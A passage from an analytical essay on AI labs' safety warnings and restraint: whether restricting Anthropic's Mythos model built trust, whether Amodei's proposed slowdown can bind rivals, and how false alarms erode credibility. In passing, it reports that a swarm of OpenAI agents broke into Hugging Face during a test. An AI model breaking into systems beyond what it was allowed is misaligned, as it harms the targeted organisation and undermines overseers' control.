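The State of AI, a marketing commentary, argues that restricting Mythos won the trust of businesses that want a supplier willing to limit its own power. It claims that Anthropic's acts of restraint "carried more commercial weight than what it shipped". The evidence is thin. Anthropic's revenue tripled around the time it promised not to show ads, but its revenue was growing fast for many reasons, and nobody seems to have asked the buyers why they bought. Still, if even some people at Anthropic believe the argument, restraint has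 become partly a marketing decision, and outsiders should treat it more like the third row of the earlier table than the second.

Customers may also conclude from a warning that they could lose access to the model. A foreign bank that had built its defenses around Fable 5 lost access on June 12 because an American official thought the model too powerful. Its managers might prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody can switch off. RANE thinks such restrictions could hand foreign sales to Chinese competitors. Ball points out that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve the hundred or so companies that a government approves. A warning that frightens officials into restricting a model costs the lab far more in sales than it can gain from a reputation for honesty.

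### Do warnings restrain rivals?

The rest of Amodei's September plan depended on other labs and on governments. After embedding evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei was not asking anyone to stop training models, but he thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

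He gave two reasons for asking now. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He had thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because the models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

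The replies were friendly. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has a large AI business, wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman promised to have "more to share soon", according to ABC News. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among competitors but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

A lab gives up little by supporting the plan, so its support proves little. A lab that is behind gains if the leader slows down, and any lab can safely support a limit that will bind its rivals equally. Amodei presented this as an advantage of the plan, since coordination would let labs do safety work without giving up their commercial position. He is right that it makes a slowdown more likely.

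Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break it. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, faced the same problem. It described four versions of a scheme in which labs would pause when a model failed tests for dangerous abilities. These ranged from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law. In one version, a single auditor would test every lab's models, and all the labs would pause if any model failed. Amodei wanted the government to grant waivers so that labs could talk to each other. Until it does, a lab can give antitrust law as its reason for not slowing down, whether or not that is the real reason.

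What OpenAI did during the next few weeks is more informative than its reply.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Promised access for outside evaluators | Slower, if it follows through |
| Late September | Released GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Faster |
| September 28 | Confirmed it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra | Slower |
| November 5 | Introduced GPT-6 Cyber | Faster |
| November 16 | Signed up four groups of evaluators with limited access | Somewhat slower |
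| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | Faster |
| November 30 | Proposed shared safety standards | Slower, if others agree |

The list doesn't show OpenAI slowing down much. Nor does it show OpenAI racing in response to Amodei's warning, because the company must have been developing most of these models before he gave it. Anthropic also released new models in September and November, though it delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. Any effect of Amodei's proposal will appear in models that labs begin training after it.

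The final entry is also ambiguous. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The two positions are compatible, but a rival would learn almost nothing from them about OpenAI's next move.

A warning that a technology is dangerous can spur rivals because it also suggests that the technology works. Suppose a lab can speed up its work and so raise its chance of winning a prize worth 10 by 20 percentage points, but doing so adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which it would lose 100. On average it gains 2 and loses 1, so it speeds up. If a competitor then warns that the technology is more dangerous than anyone thought, and the lab raises its estimate of the added risk to three points, the expected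 loss rises to 3 and the lab should not speed up. But if the same warning also convinces the lab that the prize is worth 20, the expected gain rises to 4 and the lab speeds up after all.

Which effect is stronger depends on what the warning emphasizes. The announcement of Mythos Preview gave detailed evidence of what the model could do but only general remarks about when misuse would follow, so competitors learned more about the capabilities they could gain than about the danger. Within weeks Altman was saying that OpenAI had similar results. The break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, was evidence of danger and showed little that a competitor would want, and Amodei used it to argue for slowing down. It is probably no coincidence that the one model OpenAI gave up releasing had shown related faults.

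Governments can respond to a rival's ability in the same way. Amodei's June essay urged democracies to deny advanced chips to their adversaries, and it compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called this Cold War logic. An official in Beijing who believed the comparison would have a strong reason to speed up China's AI development. That weakens the third step of Amodei's September plan, which needs that official's cooperation.

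### Repeated alarms

People can learn from false alarms which speakers to ignore. Suppose a reader thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. A careful lab warns in 20% of the years when no threat is near, and an alarmist one warns every year. After one false alarm, the reader should put the chance that the lab is careful at 17%, and after two in a row, at 4%. The reader would be right to withdraw trust this quickly, because a careful lab rarely gives two false alarms in a row.

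False alarms can reduce readers' trust only if readers recognize them as false, which is difficult with AI because most warnings have no deadline. People in tornado-prone areas know by evening whether a warning was right, which may be why false alarms there have a measurable effect on deaths. Someone who read in 2023 that AI could help terrorists still has no clear answer about whether that warning was right. Readers' trust in the labs is therefore more likely to depend on what they already thought of them.

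Warnings about AI still get attention. After seven years of them, Coxon's resignation posts drew a huge audience, and governments did more about AI in 2026 than in any earlier year. Amodei thought in June that policymakers had become unusually open to acting, partly because of a public backlash against unregulated AI. But people were responding to Mythos and the summer's break-ins as well as to warnings, and they could assess those events without trusting a forecast.

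The greater risk is that one failed warning makes people doubt the others. A voter who remembers that AI fakes did not swamp the 2024 elections may discount a warning about AI hacking, even though the evidence for that warning is much better. Labs could limit this damage by announcing when the period covered by a warning has passed without the warning coming true. Clark did this for GPT-2 in his own newsletter, five years later.
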